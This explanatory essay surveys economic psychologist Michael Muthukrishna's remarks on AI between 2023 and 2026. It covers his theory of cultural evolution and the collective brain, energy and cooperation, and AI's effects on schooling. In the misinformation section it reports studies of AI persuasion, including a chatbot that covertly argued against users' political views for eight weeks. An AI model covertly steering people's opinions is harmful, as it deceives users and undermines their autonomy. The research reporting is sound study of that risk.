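# Michael Muthukrishna's public remarks on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

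## Muthukrishna and the theory behind the remarks

Michael Muthukrishna is a professor of economic psychology at the London School of Economics (LSE) and New York University (NYU). He studies cultural evolution, or how socially learned beliefs, skills and norms change over time. In *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), a book for general readers, he argues that the social sciences now have a unifying theory of human behaviour, comparable to the periodic table in chemistry. The theory helps explain his remarks on artificial intelligence between 2023 and 2026, which were mostly brief and often made while discussing another subject.

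Muthukrishna was born in Sri Lanka in 1987 and grew up in Botswana, Papua New Guinea and Australia, as he told Times Higher Education in *Interview with Michael Muthukrishna* (2023). At the University of Queensland he studied engineering because it looked like a secure, well-paid career, and psychology because engineering alone could not answer the questions that preoccupied him. His courses included machine learning. He left engineering because of climate change. He doubted that competing countries would slow their economies to save the planet, and he wanted to help societies prepare for a changed climate. He then completed a doctorate at the University of British Columbia and held a fellowship at Harvard before joining LSE in 2016. He still uses engineering terms, describing learning as a control system with a time lag and culture as software.

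He also has a stake in AI. His LSE staff page, *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*, lists him as founder of the London School of Artificial Intelligence and Chief Science Advisor to a start-up called Electric Twin. LSE's notice for a June 2026 debate, *Will AI secure humanity's future?*, lists him as co-founder of the school and Scientific Advisor to the company. Electric Twin builds "synthetic audiences", simulated groups of people on which a business can test a message or product before real customers see it. Its founders, Ben Warner and Alex Cooper, both worked at 10 Downing Street. According to UKTN (2026), they combine real-world surveys with large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce and respond to language. Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026) reported $14 million in new funding for the company. When Muthukrishna speaks well of AI, he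 is therefore also an adviser to a company whose product depends on language models imitating people accurately.

His academic work has moved in the same direction. In 2026, his NYU lab and psychologist Sydney Levine's lab advertised a shared research position, *Postdoctoral Associate (Levine/Muthukrishna Lab)*, on cultural evolution, moral judgment and AI safety.

### Cultural evolution

Animals can adapt to a new environment through their genes, over many generations, or by learning through trial and error within one lifetime. Humans rely heavily on a third method, copying what other people already know.

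In *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast hosted by Spencer Greenberg, Muthukrishna explained when copying others is the best strategy. He drew on mathematical models that Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built, largely in the 1980s. If the environment hardly changes, genetic adaptation works best. Human skin colour, for example, tracks latitude because sunlight at a given latitude stays the same. If the environment changes constantly, old knowledge is useless and each animal must find things out for itself. Copying works best between these extremes. Suppose a drought comes once in fifty years. You have never seen one, and perhaps your parents haven't either, but your grandmother remembers where the tribe found water last time.

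Ice cores later provided a record of ancient climate, and Muthukrishna says it fits the theory, with wild swings followed by moderate variation at about the time humans emerged. In *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, he raised the obvious objection that other animals lived through the same climate and did not become human. He suspects that walking upright made the difference because it freed the hands to carry tools and gesture, but he told Carroll that the models for this part are weaker.

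His favourite evidence that humans copy differently is a puzzle-box experiment, which he credited to Victoria Horner and Andy Whiten in *A Theory of Everyone*, a December 2024 Quillette podcast episode. The box has a hole in the top and another in the side. An experimenter pokes a stick through the top hole, then the side hole, and gets a reward out. Young chimpanzees and children both watch and then repeat the two steps, the chimpanzees for fruit and the children for a sticker.

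The experimenter then does the same thing with a transparent box, so anyone can see that the stick in the top hole does nothing but hit a barrier. The chimpanzees skip that step and go straight to the side, but the children still do both steps.

Carroll remarked that a cynic might conclude the chimpanzees are cleverer. Muthukrishna says "we're smart 'cause we're dumb". A learner who drops every step that seems pointless will also drop useful steps whose purpose is hard to see, and much of what people need to know involves such steps. Someone worked out that brushing our teeth prevents cavities, and most of us copy the habit without being able to explain how cavities form.

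He then argues that culture evolves in the strict sense, because it has the variation, transmission and selection that any evolving system needs. Culture varies because people do different things for different reasons. It is transmitted because people copy one another faithfully enough for practices to survive. Selection occurs because people prefer to copy those who are successful, expert or already copied by others. This selection is crude, since a boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter in the camp may copy the man's beard and gods as well as his weapons. That does not matter much, provided that useful practices spread more often than useless ones.

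The puzzle box is good evidence for transmission, one of these three ingredients. It cannot show knowledge accumulating over generations, because the experiment lasts a few minutes and nobody improves on the method. Muthukrishna uses history to show that, and counting is his best case. Some small societies count "one, two, three, many". Other societies counted further with fingers and stones, but you cannot hold up zero stones or minus two, and zero took centuries to be accepted as a number. Mathematicians struggled with negative numbers until the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when the number line replaced objects with positions. Young children now learn negative numbers at school because they are given this better tool, though their brains are no better than their ancestors'. Muthukrishna calls such learned ways of thinking cultural software, as opposed to the brain's hardware, and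 he has compared them with ChatGPT running on a chip.

### The collective brain

If knowledge builds up this way, it soon exceeds what any one person can know. Muthukrishna therefore treats the population as the unit that innovates, by sharing and recombining ideas, and calls it a collective brain.

He illustrated this for Greenberg with simple arithmetic. A person with ten units of mental capacity and ten skills to learn reaches level one in each by spreading the capacity evenly. In a larger society, the same person can put all ten units into one skill, reach level ten, and leave the other nine skills to other people. A doctor in New York can spend a career on one small part of the kidney system, while a doctor in a small town has to do a bit of everything.

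In this example, ten specialists have the same total capacity as ten generalists, a hundred units, and nobody has become more intelligent. But the specialists as a group have level-ten skill in all ten subjects, while the generalists have it in none. The specialists gain from this only if they deal with one another, because each is now hopeless at nine things that matter. A collective brain therefore needs cooperation as well as many people.

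Muthukrishna argues that an innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. In his view, if the ideas were in circulation, somebody was going to combine them. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading the same books and travelling among islands.

Greenberg wasn't persuaded and offered Einstein as a counterexample. In a single year, at 26, Einstein published papers on the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion, special relativity and the equivalence of mass and energy. Greenberg said that lots of people had the same information as Einstein, and none of them did anything comparable with it.

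Muthukrishna replied that Einstein had unusual information. Einstein worked in a patent office in Bern, reading applications for electrical devices that synchronised clocks, at a time when knowledge spread poorly. Muthukrishna thinks a leading physicist of today, in the same job and with the same access, would do as much and probably more. He also argued that because the world had perhaps two billion people then and has eight billion now, and far more of them get an education, the most able people alive should be further above average than ever. He said we fail to notice them because there are so many. He accepted that super-geniuses exist, but claimed that raw ability was not what set Einstein apart.

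Greenberg found the statistical argument compelling in principle but could not reconcile it with the people he saw around him. I think Greenberg was more persuasive about Einstein himself. Clock patents might help to explain special relativity, which depends on what it means for two distant clocks to agree, but they have nothing to do with Brownian motion or the photoelectric effect. Muthukrishna's two arguments also conflict. Calculus and natural selection suggest that several people were in a position to make the discovery, whereas his account of Einstein depends on one man in a unique position. A more modest claim still holds, which is that a society that wants new ideas does better to connect many educated people than to wait for a genius. Greenberg would accept most of that, since he sees innovation as a mixture of gifted individuals, education, incentives and culture.

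### The energy ceiling

Muthukrishna's theory differs most from other accounts of cultural evolution in how it treats the energy that collective brains need. He holds that available energy limits what a society can do, and he calls this limit the energy ceiling. There is also a floor, set by how efficiently people use energy. Heating a house, for example, takes some minimum number of joules, however good the insulation. He calls the gap between the floor and the ceiling "the space of the possible". Coal, oil and gas raised the ceiling enormously during the Industrial Revolution, but he believes it is now coming down.

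The figures he gives most often concern the discovery of oil. In Behavioral Scientist's *Understanding Energy Is Essential to Understanding Ourselves*, an edited interview, he said that one barrel of oil provided enough energy to find another thousand in 1919, a hundred in 1950 and five by 2010. On Mindscape he gave 1951 instead of 1950. He presents these numbers as typical of every measure of energy return.

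The ratio of oil found to oil used in finding it fell two-hundredfold between 1919 and 2010, but a society lives on the energy left over after the search. By Muthukrishna's figures, that was 99.9% of the oil found in 1919, 99% in 1950 and 80% in 2010. The first tenfold drop in the ratio therefore reduced the share left over by less than one percentage point, while the later drop reduced it by 19. Any further fall from five would hurt badly, so the worry is reasonable, though it is more about what comes next than about a loss already suffered. The figures also cover only the finding of oil and don't directly measure gas, nuclear or solar power. Muthukrishna told Carroll that the energy sector is only about 5% of the economy.

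He nevertheless dates the squeeze to the oil crisis of the 1970s, after which, he says, Americans had only an even chance of being better off than their parents. Robert Antonucci, a reader, objected in a comment on the Mindscape transcript that median income flattened while mean income kept rising. If so, total income kept growing and the problem was its distribution.

Muthukrishna links scarce energy to conflict through what he calls the scale of cooperation, the size of the group within which people work together, from family to nation. People help relatives because they share genes, friends because friends return favours, and strangers because of reputation or because institutions such as courts and police enforce agreements. All of these operate at once, and the smaller scales can undermine the larger, as when a president gives a contract to his son and puts cooperation within the family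 ahead of cooperation within the state. On this view, the puzzle is why some countries have so little corruption, since corruption itself needs no special explanation.

His answer is that people cooperate at the largest scale that still benefits each of them. Abundant energy makes large groups worthwhile, because there are big rewards that only a large group can reach. When energy runs short, the rewards shrink and life becomes zero-sum, so one party's gain is another's loss. He illustrated this for Carroll with a pizza business. In a growing economy, a neighbour's successful pizzeria is a sign that you should open one too. In a stagnant economy, the neighbour has taken part of a fixed market, and your best move may be to burn down their pizzeria.

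Old divisions then start to matter. Muthukrishna compares economic growth to buses arriving at a crowded stop, where some people have passes that take them to the front and some groups let their friends push in. Everyone else grumbles and waits if a bus comes every five minutes, but if one comes every hour, they fight and look for allies among their own kind. In the passage of the book that he read aloud for Quillette, people end up "polarised into ever smaller cooperative groups".

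Muthukrishna's theory relies heavily on energy, perhaps too heavily. He told Behavioral Scientist that in his group's models, pretty much nothing except capturing more energy moves people from one scale of cooperation to the next. Yet he spoke approvingly to Greenberg about research by Joseph Henrich and colleagues on the medieval Church, whose ban on cousin marriage broke up Europe's tribes and led in time to more individualism and democracy. The ban was a change of rules, and it came centuries before coal power. He could reply that it only removed obstacles to larger-scale cooperation. The theory is also hard to test, because he allows that the mere perception of slower growth can set people against one another, so a rise in conflict is poor evidence that energy has actually run short.

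Muthukrishna thinks that abundance is a precondition for peaceful cooperation on a large scale, but that energy alone is not enough, and societies can stay stuck at a smaller scale long after it arrives. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has plenty of energy, he points out, but a small elite working with foreign companies takes the benefit.

### The record

Podchaser's directory entry *Michael Muthukrishna* lists 21 episodes with him on 18 podcasts, nearly twenty hours in all. Very little of the material about the book concerns AI. Clearer Thinking and Mindscape both published full transcripts. AI comes up twice in the Clearer Thinking transcript, in a list of the book's topics and in the ChatGPT comparison. On Mindscape, Muthukrishna makes the same comparison, mentions Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and refers to pupils practising their skills with AI. Quillette also published its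 conversation as text, which begins with a long reading from the book about energy and social conflict.

The two magazine interviews are edited and shorter. AI appears once in the Behavioral Scientist interview, in a list of world-changing discoveries that goes back to fire, and the only related material in the Times Higher Education interview is the machine-learning course. Razib Khan's *Michael Muthukrishna*, on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, and Radius of Reason's *Solving the Metacrisis with a Theory of Everyone* are audio recordings without transcripts. The published notes for the second mention growth and energy but not AI. The LSE debate of June 2026 was about AI, but its notice gives only the question and the four speakers, not which side Muthukrishna took.

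## Intelligence, work, inequality and information in the book interviews

### ChatGPT and the brain

Muthukrishna's most substantial remark about AI in his interviews for the book compares people with ChatGPT, mainly to make a point about people. On Mindscape in October 2023, he told Sean Carroll that anyone who wants to understand ChatGPT, or pivot tables in Excel, should look at the software, not the processor. He said the same of human thinking, and added that the answer isn't in the neuroscience. In February 2024 he repeated the comparison to Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking, saying "Human intelligence is also in the software."

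His evidence comes largely from schooling. In the early 1930s the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria went to Uzbekistan, where schools were just spreading. He told people that bears are white where it snows and that it snows in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. People who had been to school said white, while those without schooling said that they had never been there, or that they had once seen a brown bear. Muthukrishna told Greenberg that his own group found much the same in southern Africa with a question about a faraway place where people build boats out of sand. People without schooling guessed that a boat from there would be wooden, and laughed at the suggestion of sand.

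Greenberg wondered whether the unschooled people were rejecting a silly premise, which schoolchildren learn to play along with. Muthukrishna agreed. In his view, unschooled people can reason perfectly well, but it takes training to reason from premises that contradict experience. The experiments are therefore good evidence that school changes how people handle hypothetical questions, a much narrower ability than intelligence. He also makes a broader argument from IQ scores, which rose too fast over the twentieth century for genetic change to explain. He credits schools with most of the rise, though he noted that scores have since levelled off in rich countries and in some cases fallen.

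The comparison treats two different kinds of software as alike. Programmers wrote Excel line by line, and another programmer can read the code for a pivot table to see how it works. The human-written code for a large language model is shorter and consists mostly of instructions for multiplying numbers. The model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can read them like a program. To learn how a model does something, researchers have to probe and alter its insides and watch what happens, much as neuroscientists do with brains. This makes ChatGPT an awkward example for someone who wants to leave neuroscience out.

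In another way, the weights suit Muthukrishna's theory better than ordinary software would, because a model learns them from text that people have written and so gets its skills from accumulated culture, as a child does. But an engineer can copy the weights exactly onto another machine, whereas a pupil has to rebuild a teacher's knowledge from words and examples, which physically changes the pupil's brain. Learned software and hardware are therefore not cleanly separate in people. The brain also limits what anyone can learn, and a chimpanzee's could not run our software. Muthukrishna told Carroll that human brains have tripled in size since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, and he attributes the growth to the need to store more knowledge.

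The comparison still works for explaining why people with similar brains think so differently in different centuries, which is mostly how he uses it. A month after their conversation, Carroll (2023) warned in *AI Thinks Different* that it is "extremely misleading" to apply words like "intelligence" and "values" to AI without thinking about what they mean there. The warning mostly doesn't apply to Muthukrishna, because he used ChatGPT to explain people and did not claim that it thinks as they do. Two systems can both learn and end up with very different abilities, so the comparison doesn't show that human and artificial intelligence are alike, though a listener could easily take it that way.

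### Mozart and the rerun universe

He also discussed machines and creativity at a salon in London in the summer of 2023, shortly before the book came out. A foundation that funds his research on the intelligence of groups hosted the event, and he spoke alongside Agnieszka Pilat, a painter who uses two robots as assistants. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Embracing the Future of Humanity with Art & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he allowed that researchers might be able to describe how artists borrow from one another, recombine what they borrow and try to stand out, and that generative AI might come up with some of the same things. He then imagined restarting the universe. People would rediscover atoms, the periodic table and the Earth's path around the Sun. "But I don't think we would get back Mozart," he said, or Lana Del Rey. He called that uniqueness "very human".

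This limits his idea of the collective brain, under which somebody was bound to combine the ideas behind calculus. Scientists tend to converge because evidence exposes their mistakes, but songwriters have no similar check.

The thought experiment shows that art depends on accidents of history, but it doesn't show that only humans can make art. Being unrepeatable doesn't distinguish Mozart from a machine, because many things are unrepeatable. If evolution ran again, there might be no peacocks, and if engineers retrained an image generator from different random starting numbers, it would produce different pictures.

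Pilat made a different argument. "No machine is the artist," she said, because artists take up new technologies to tell stories, and the machine is only part of the ecosystem in which they work. Her argument depends on who has something to express, so it would hold even if a machine's pictures were as unrepeatable as Mozart's music. She was also more specific than Muthukrishna about AI in general. She thought that AI models give a skewed picture because they learn from the internet, where people don't live, and she expected AI to solve many problems in medicine. Muthukrishna said that several futures were possible and that he was optimistic, but his reason was that people now understand how societies work.

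### Wealth, land and the missing forecast about jobs

Muthukrishna made no forecast about AI and jobs on either Mindscape or Clearer Thinking. He came closest in October 2023, when he made an argument to Carroll about inequality, but it concerned the economy in general.

He doubts that people object to inequality as such. He said they want fairness, meaning that what people get out should match what they put in. In his example of a bus queue, somebody who gets up early should get a seat. He said society starts to break down when people find that they will never get one, however early they get up, because of where they were born or who their parents are.

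He then distinguished wealth creation from wealth appropriation. Appropriation means taking a share of wealth without adding any, as do monopolists and families that have charged rent on the same land for centuries. His examples of creation were Apple, Windows and Amazon. Amazon "put a bunch of high streets and malls out of work", he said, but it served consumers more efficiently, so its creator may keep part of the gain and bet it on something new. He did not say what should happen to the people who worked in the shops.

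Carroll asked whether a very rich society could keep enough competition to drive innovation and still make its poorest members much better off. Muthukrishna replied that redistribution reduces innovation. Hardly any of Europe's hundred biggest companies were founded this century, he said, and Europeans live partly off American inventions. America gets those inventions by encouraging large numbers of people to try something that will probably fail, which is why he calls Silicon Valley a "graveyard of failure". His argument gives some reason to think there is a trade-off, but Carroll was asking whether a society might reasonably accept it, and Muthukrishna said only that a society can choose to redistribute more.

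He objects most to unearned wealth that families pass down until little is left for everyone else. He told Carroll that a bigger inheritance tax would be great in principle, but that the rich avoid it through planning or by moving their money abroad, and that it goes against people's wish to provide for their children. He prefers a land value tax, which taxes the land itself but not the buildings or anything else the owner does there. An income tax can discourage work and a sales tax can discourage buying, but no tax can reduce the amount of land. The owner of a city plot also pays the same whether the plot is empty or holds a block of flats, and so has a reason to build. Muthukrishna said that such a tax could replace income, sales and capital gains taxes and still pay for the American military and Medicare. He added that 25,000 people own half of Britain, and that he thought a tenth of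 Americans own about 60% of their country.

The argument about incentives is sound, but the claim about revenue is much bolder. A government cannot go on taking more from land each year than the land would fetch in rent, because owners would give it up. The revenue claim therefore depends on how much rent a country's land could earn, and he gave Carroll no figure for that. A reader commenting on the transcript objected that people who own forest or wild land would have to build on it to pay the tax. Governments could ban building there, which would lower both the land's market value and the tax, but somebody would have to choose which land to protect. Muthukrishna admits that the politics are daunting. He would start in what he calls startup cities, which would have the autonomy to try new rules.

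He did not apply any of this to AI companies in these two interviews, so applying it to them is an inference. A company whose model does people's accounts for a tenth of the usual price looks like Amazon, because it creates wealth even though it puts accountants out of work. A company that controls scarce chips and raises its prices without improving anything looks more like the landlord. A company could also start as the first kind and become the second once its competitors have gone.

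The accountant is a harder case. She can get up as early as she likes and still not get a seat, so the result is unfair by Muthukrishna's own standard, even though nobody has appropriated anything. His remedy, a land value tax, would not help her much either. An AI company's profits come mainly from software and computing, so the tax would take little of them unless the owners went on to buy land.

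### A second enlightenment

Towards the end of the Mindscape conversation, Carroll asked about people in the same country who get their knowledge from very different sources. If someone keeps hearing that the buses rarely come and that the drivers discriminate against him, this causes trouble even if it is false.

Muthukrishna said the internet has started a "second enlightenment", a term he thinks describes the present better than a fourth or fifth industrial revolution. In his account, tweets and shared articles drive this enlightenment as coffee shops, pamphlets and books drove the first. He included those that make people angry, and said they do so because they expose people to ideas from outside their own group.

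He also described an opposing effect. He said that the internet creates new tribes, because someone with an unusual interest who may be alone in a village can find enough like-minded people online to form a group. He mentioned 30,000 people on Reddit who discuss the benefits of carrying sand in their pockets, and about 300,000 who staple bread to trees. At the London salon a few months earlier, he had described the same process more warmly, as a way for people to find others who share their values and to stop feeling weird. On Mindscape he said that the groups can also compete with one another. He called it an empirical question whether people now live in silos or meet more ideas than before, and said that both are true.

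He was much firmer about the cause of the trouble. "It was never about misinformation," he told Carroll. "It was about whom we trust." He said that some people have always announced the end of the world or told others that they are being cheated, and that who listens depends on circumstances. He believes that people have lost trust in institutions, and partly as a result in one another, so they have become choosier about their sources. Carroll said that some institutions deserve distrust. Muthukrishna traced the loss of trust to the falling energy ceiling, because he attributes roughly half of economic growth to energy.

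He was talking about news and social media, and did not mention chatbots. But chatbots can be used to test his claim that information counts for little, because they can give a person any amount of information without belonging to that person's tribe or having earned any trust. If he is right, talking to a chatbot should hardly change anyone's mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports large changes in opinions and donations across four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to that group, 56 elite debaters,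 including four world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The researchers also looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. That experiment changed several things at once, so on its own it doesn't show whether the advantage came from the facts or the amount of text.

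*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It reports experiments in which an AI talked with people who believed conspiracy theories. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. Halving the length of the replies left most of the effect intact, and so did warning people that the AI would try to change their minds. The effect dropped sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Conspiracy theories are a very clear case of misinformation, and in these experiments the information people received mattered a great deal.

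The British experiments support Muthukrishna's broader theory more than his remark about misinformation. According to the theory, people accept most of what they know without checking it, and the participants did the same. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If audiences can't tell true claims from false ones, it matters a great deal whom they choose to listen to.

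It also matters whom people think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. People argued less with the supposed AI and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in arguing with it, and that trust had little to do with it.

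Persuasion that has a large effect in a single conversation may also matter little in ordinary life. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) argued that campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use these systems, but that there is no sign of them working outside experiments.

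*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment, appeared days later. In it, 3,160 people received a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

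The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Perhaps the subject seldom came up, or people took little notice when it did. Either explanation would fit Muthukrishna's view that what matters is whom people listen to, but wouldn't show that trust is the reason. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same facts from a source they trust and from one they don't.

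## AI in education and the question of cultural sameness

Muthukrishna has spoken about AI most directly when discussing schools. Schools are unusually important in his theory because each generation has to catch up on several thousand years of accumulated knowledge before it can add anything. He told Carroll on Mindscape that if people stopped passing that knowledge on, "we'd literally become dumber".

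### Estonia and the calculator

Muthukrishna had been in Estonia the week before that conversation. He wanted to know why its pupils scored near the top in PISA, the international tests in mathematics, reading and science run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He said that only a handful of East Asian countries did better and that Estonia spent less per pupil than the OECD average.

His explanation begins in 1991, when Estonia left the Soviet Union and only half the country had a telephone. The Tiger Leap Foundation later gave pupils computers, connected schools to the internet and trained teachers. Schools and municipalities had a lot of autonomy, so the central government had to offer incentives instead of giving orders. Teachers could raise their pay by sharing what they had learned on a network called School Life, and could travel abroad to look for ideas. Schools tested new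 methods locally, and the methods that worked spread to the rest of the country.

One of these trials used the ideas of Conrad Wolfram, who wants pupils to learn what a derivative means and leave the mechanical calculation to computers. Muthukrishna said that Wolfram has products to sell, but agreed with him. Muthukrishna's own middle-school teacher had told the class to learn mental arithmetic because they wouldn't have a calculator in their pockets. "He didn't foresee the iPhone," Muthukrishna said. He told Greenberg the same story on Clearer Thinking, adding that it makes little sense to memorise facts that anyone can look up.

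Muthukrishna mentioned AI when describing a more radical trial, in which Estonian schools were swapping homework and schoolwork. Pupils studied new material at home, taught by "the best minds", and came to school to practise, where the teacher helped them use the internet and AI to work on their skills. He justified the swap by arguing that nobody can pitch one lesson to 20 or 30 children of different abilities, so the slower ones get left behind and the faster ones get ignored.

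He gave Carroll no results from this trial. Estonia's high scores aren't evidence that it worked, because Estonia already had them while the trial was still running. Moving lessons into the home also gives parents some of the work. A commenter on the Mindscape transcript, who signed herself "Mom in Estonia", wrote that she was helping a child with middle-school homework at the expense of her own university studies. Children whose parents have less time or education could easily be worse off, even if the classroom part of the change works well.

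In a later paper, *AI Can Revolutionise Education but Technology Is Not Enough*, Muthukrishna, Dai and colleagues (2025) offer a better comparison, between Tiger Leap and One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap laptops to children, mostly in poorer countries. They blame failures like that of One Laptop per Child on faith in technical fixes, weak infrastructure, weak support for teachers and a lack of local adaptation. In Peru the programme handed out about 900,000 devices over a decade, with no measurable effect on reading or mathematics, according to Brookings' *Will AI in education succeed?* Uruguay's Plan Ceibal did better. LSE's *AI in education* (2025), a summary of the paper, attributes this to the teacher training and institutional reform that came with the laptops.

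UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025) quotes Muthukrishna as saying, on a panel organised by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in December 2025, that children given laptops and internet access "wouldn't do much unless the teachers were also trained". He said the lessons also had to be local and part of the curriculum, and that "AI works the same way". The Star's *AI's impact could worsen gaps between the world's rich and poor* (2025) quotes him at the same event as saying that people "tend to overemphasize the role of technology".

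The comparison with laptops is helpful for a ministry about to buy a million chatbot licences, but it misses one difference. A laptop is useless to a child who doesn't know what to do with it. A chatbot can explain how to use it, and will do the child's homework if asked. Without a trained teacher, a laptop is mostly a waste of money, but a chatbot may teach the child a good deal or may stop the child learning.

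### A participant in thinking

Muthukrishna described that difference himself in a 2025 interview for Futurum Careers' *Social sciences and AI*, a set of profiles of LSE researchers written for students. He said that spell-checkers and the internet were tools, but that generative AI can plan, draft, explain and give feedback, and so "is moving from being a tool to a participant in cognition". This goes further than his 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with the brain, which he used mainly to explain people.

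Muthukrishna expects AI to give each learner a personal tutor with continuous feedback. He also expects translation and text-to-speech to let more children take part, and teachers to spend less time on administration and more on mentoring. He said AI, "done right", would expand people's capabilities as well as raise their test scores.

His main worry is dependence on AI. He told Futurum that AI becomes a threat when it is "thinking for you" and not teaching you how to think. He added that biased recommendations can steer who learns what, and that AI brings surveillance into the classroom. Children may form one-sided attachments to machines that seem human, and may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a person, though its advice may be wrong or unsafe. Schools might replace teachers to save money, which would leave pupils with less human contact. If the best tools reach only children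 who are already advantaged, the gap between them and other children will widen.

That last danger is also a theme of a UNDP report on inequality between countries, which covers Asia and the Pacific. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) identifies Muthukrishna as the principal author. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article based on the report, about a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. A virtual tutor could do the most good in village schools with no mathematics teacher, but those schools are among the least likely to have a reliable connection.

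Muthukrishna's remedy, which resembles what he admired in Estonia, is to let teachers and schools try different approaches and share what they learn, so that the profession works as a collective brain. He advises pupils to frame good questions, check sources and protect their privacy. The advice to check sources is in some tension with what he told Greenberg about memorising facts, because a pupil needs to know roughly when the Black Death happened to notice that a chatbot has put it in the wrong century.

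Futurum also reports that he has done research based on a survey with UNDP of AI education policies in all 193 UN member states, and that his team now helps governments carry out such policies. Futurum gives neither the survey's method nor its findings, so the survey can't yet support any particular claim he makes. Two smaller reviews by other researchers, both summarised in *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), suggest what the findings might be. Schiff read 24 national AI strategies in 2022 and found that many treated education as a way to produce AI specialists and digitally skilled workers. They contained far less about how AI might change teaching and assessment, or how to protect learners. Shi's 2025 review of 50 strategies found a similar emphasis on the workforce.

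If the other countries are like these, governments have planned for pupils' future jobs in more detail than for their current lessons. But policy documents show only what governments intend, and finding out whether AI helps or harms a learner requires evidence from classrooms.

### What happens when the AI does the thinking

Muthukrishna's warning, as he worded it to Futurum, is almost true by definition, since nobody would praise a tutor that fails to teach. It can be tested if "thinking for you" means giving pupils the answers. If the warning is right, pupils who practise with such an AI should do worse on their own than pupils who never had it.

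Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran that test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey and published the results in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without help. One group practised with their books and notes. A second group also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, then a leading language model. A third group had a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor. Teachers supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints but not the answer.

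During practice, students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who never had it, a drop that the tutor version largely prevented.

The result supports Muthukrishna's warning much more than his hopes. Students who more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor did about as well in the exam as those who had only books. Bastani and colleagues changed two things at once. The tutor withheld answers and had correct ones to work from, whereas ordinary GPT-4 gave answers and often made mistakes. The trial can't show how much of the harm came from students being given answers and how much from those answers being wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should reduce the harm from wrong answers but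 gives pupils even less reason to do the work themselves.

Someone who shares Wolfram's view could reply that the exam measured the wrong thing, because adults have AI at work and testing students without it resembles the teacher's warning about calculators. That argument is fair for long division but weaker for knowing which calculation a problem calls for or whether an answer makes sense, which Wolfram himself wants schools to teach. A better exam would have two parts, one without AI and one in which students have to direct the AI and catch its errors.

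Muthukrishna believes that people became clever by copying what they don't understand, as the children did with the puzzle box. Chatbots raise a question for this theory, because a pupil who copies an answer from one seems to be doing the same. I think the difference is that the children learned a procedure they could repeat next week and show to a friend, whereas a pupil who copies "x = 7" has learned nothing that works on the next equation. Cultural evolution depends on people passing on methods, so an AI that demonstrates a method could fit the theory very well, even if the pupil doesn't understand at first why it works.

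The teacher's role matters in other trials too. Brookings describes educational software in Gujarat, in western India, that Linden evaluated in 2008. Pupils lost ground when the software replaced lessons with a teacher but gained when they used it outside school hours to supplement those lessons. Two randomised trials of generative AI tutors, in Nigeria and Ghana, found gains when teachers remained present and involved. Some evidence therefore supports Muthukrishna's fear of replacing teachers to save money, though trials in which a teacher was always present can't show how the same tutor would perform alone, as it would have to in a school with no teacher.

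The Turkish trial makes his remedy look harder to carry out than he suggests. Local experiments improve a school system only if people can tell which ones worked. In Turkey, students who used ordinary GPT-4 did better on classwork but learned less without realising it. A school that judged by classwork and enthusiasm would have recommended the harmful version to other schools.

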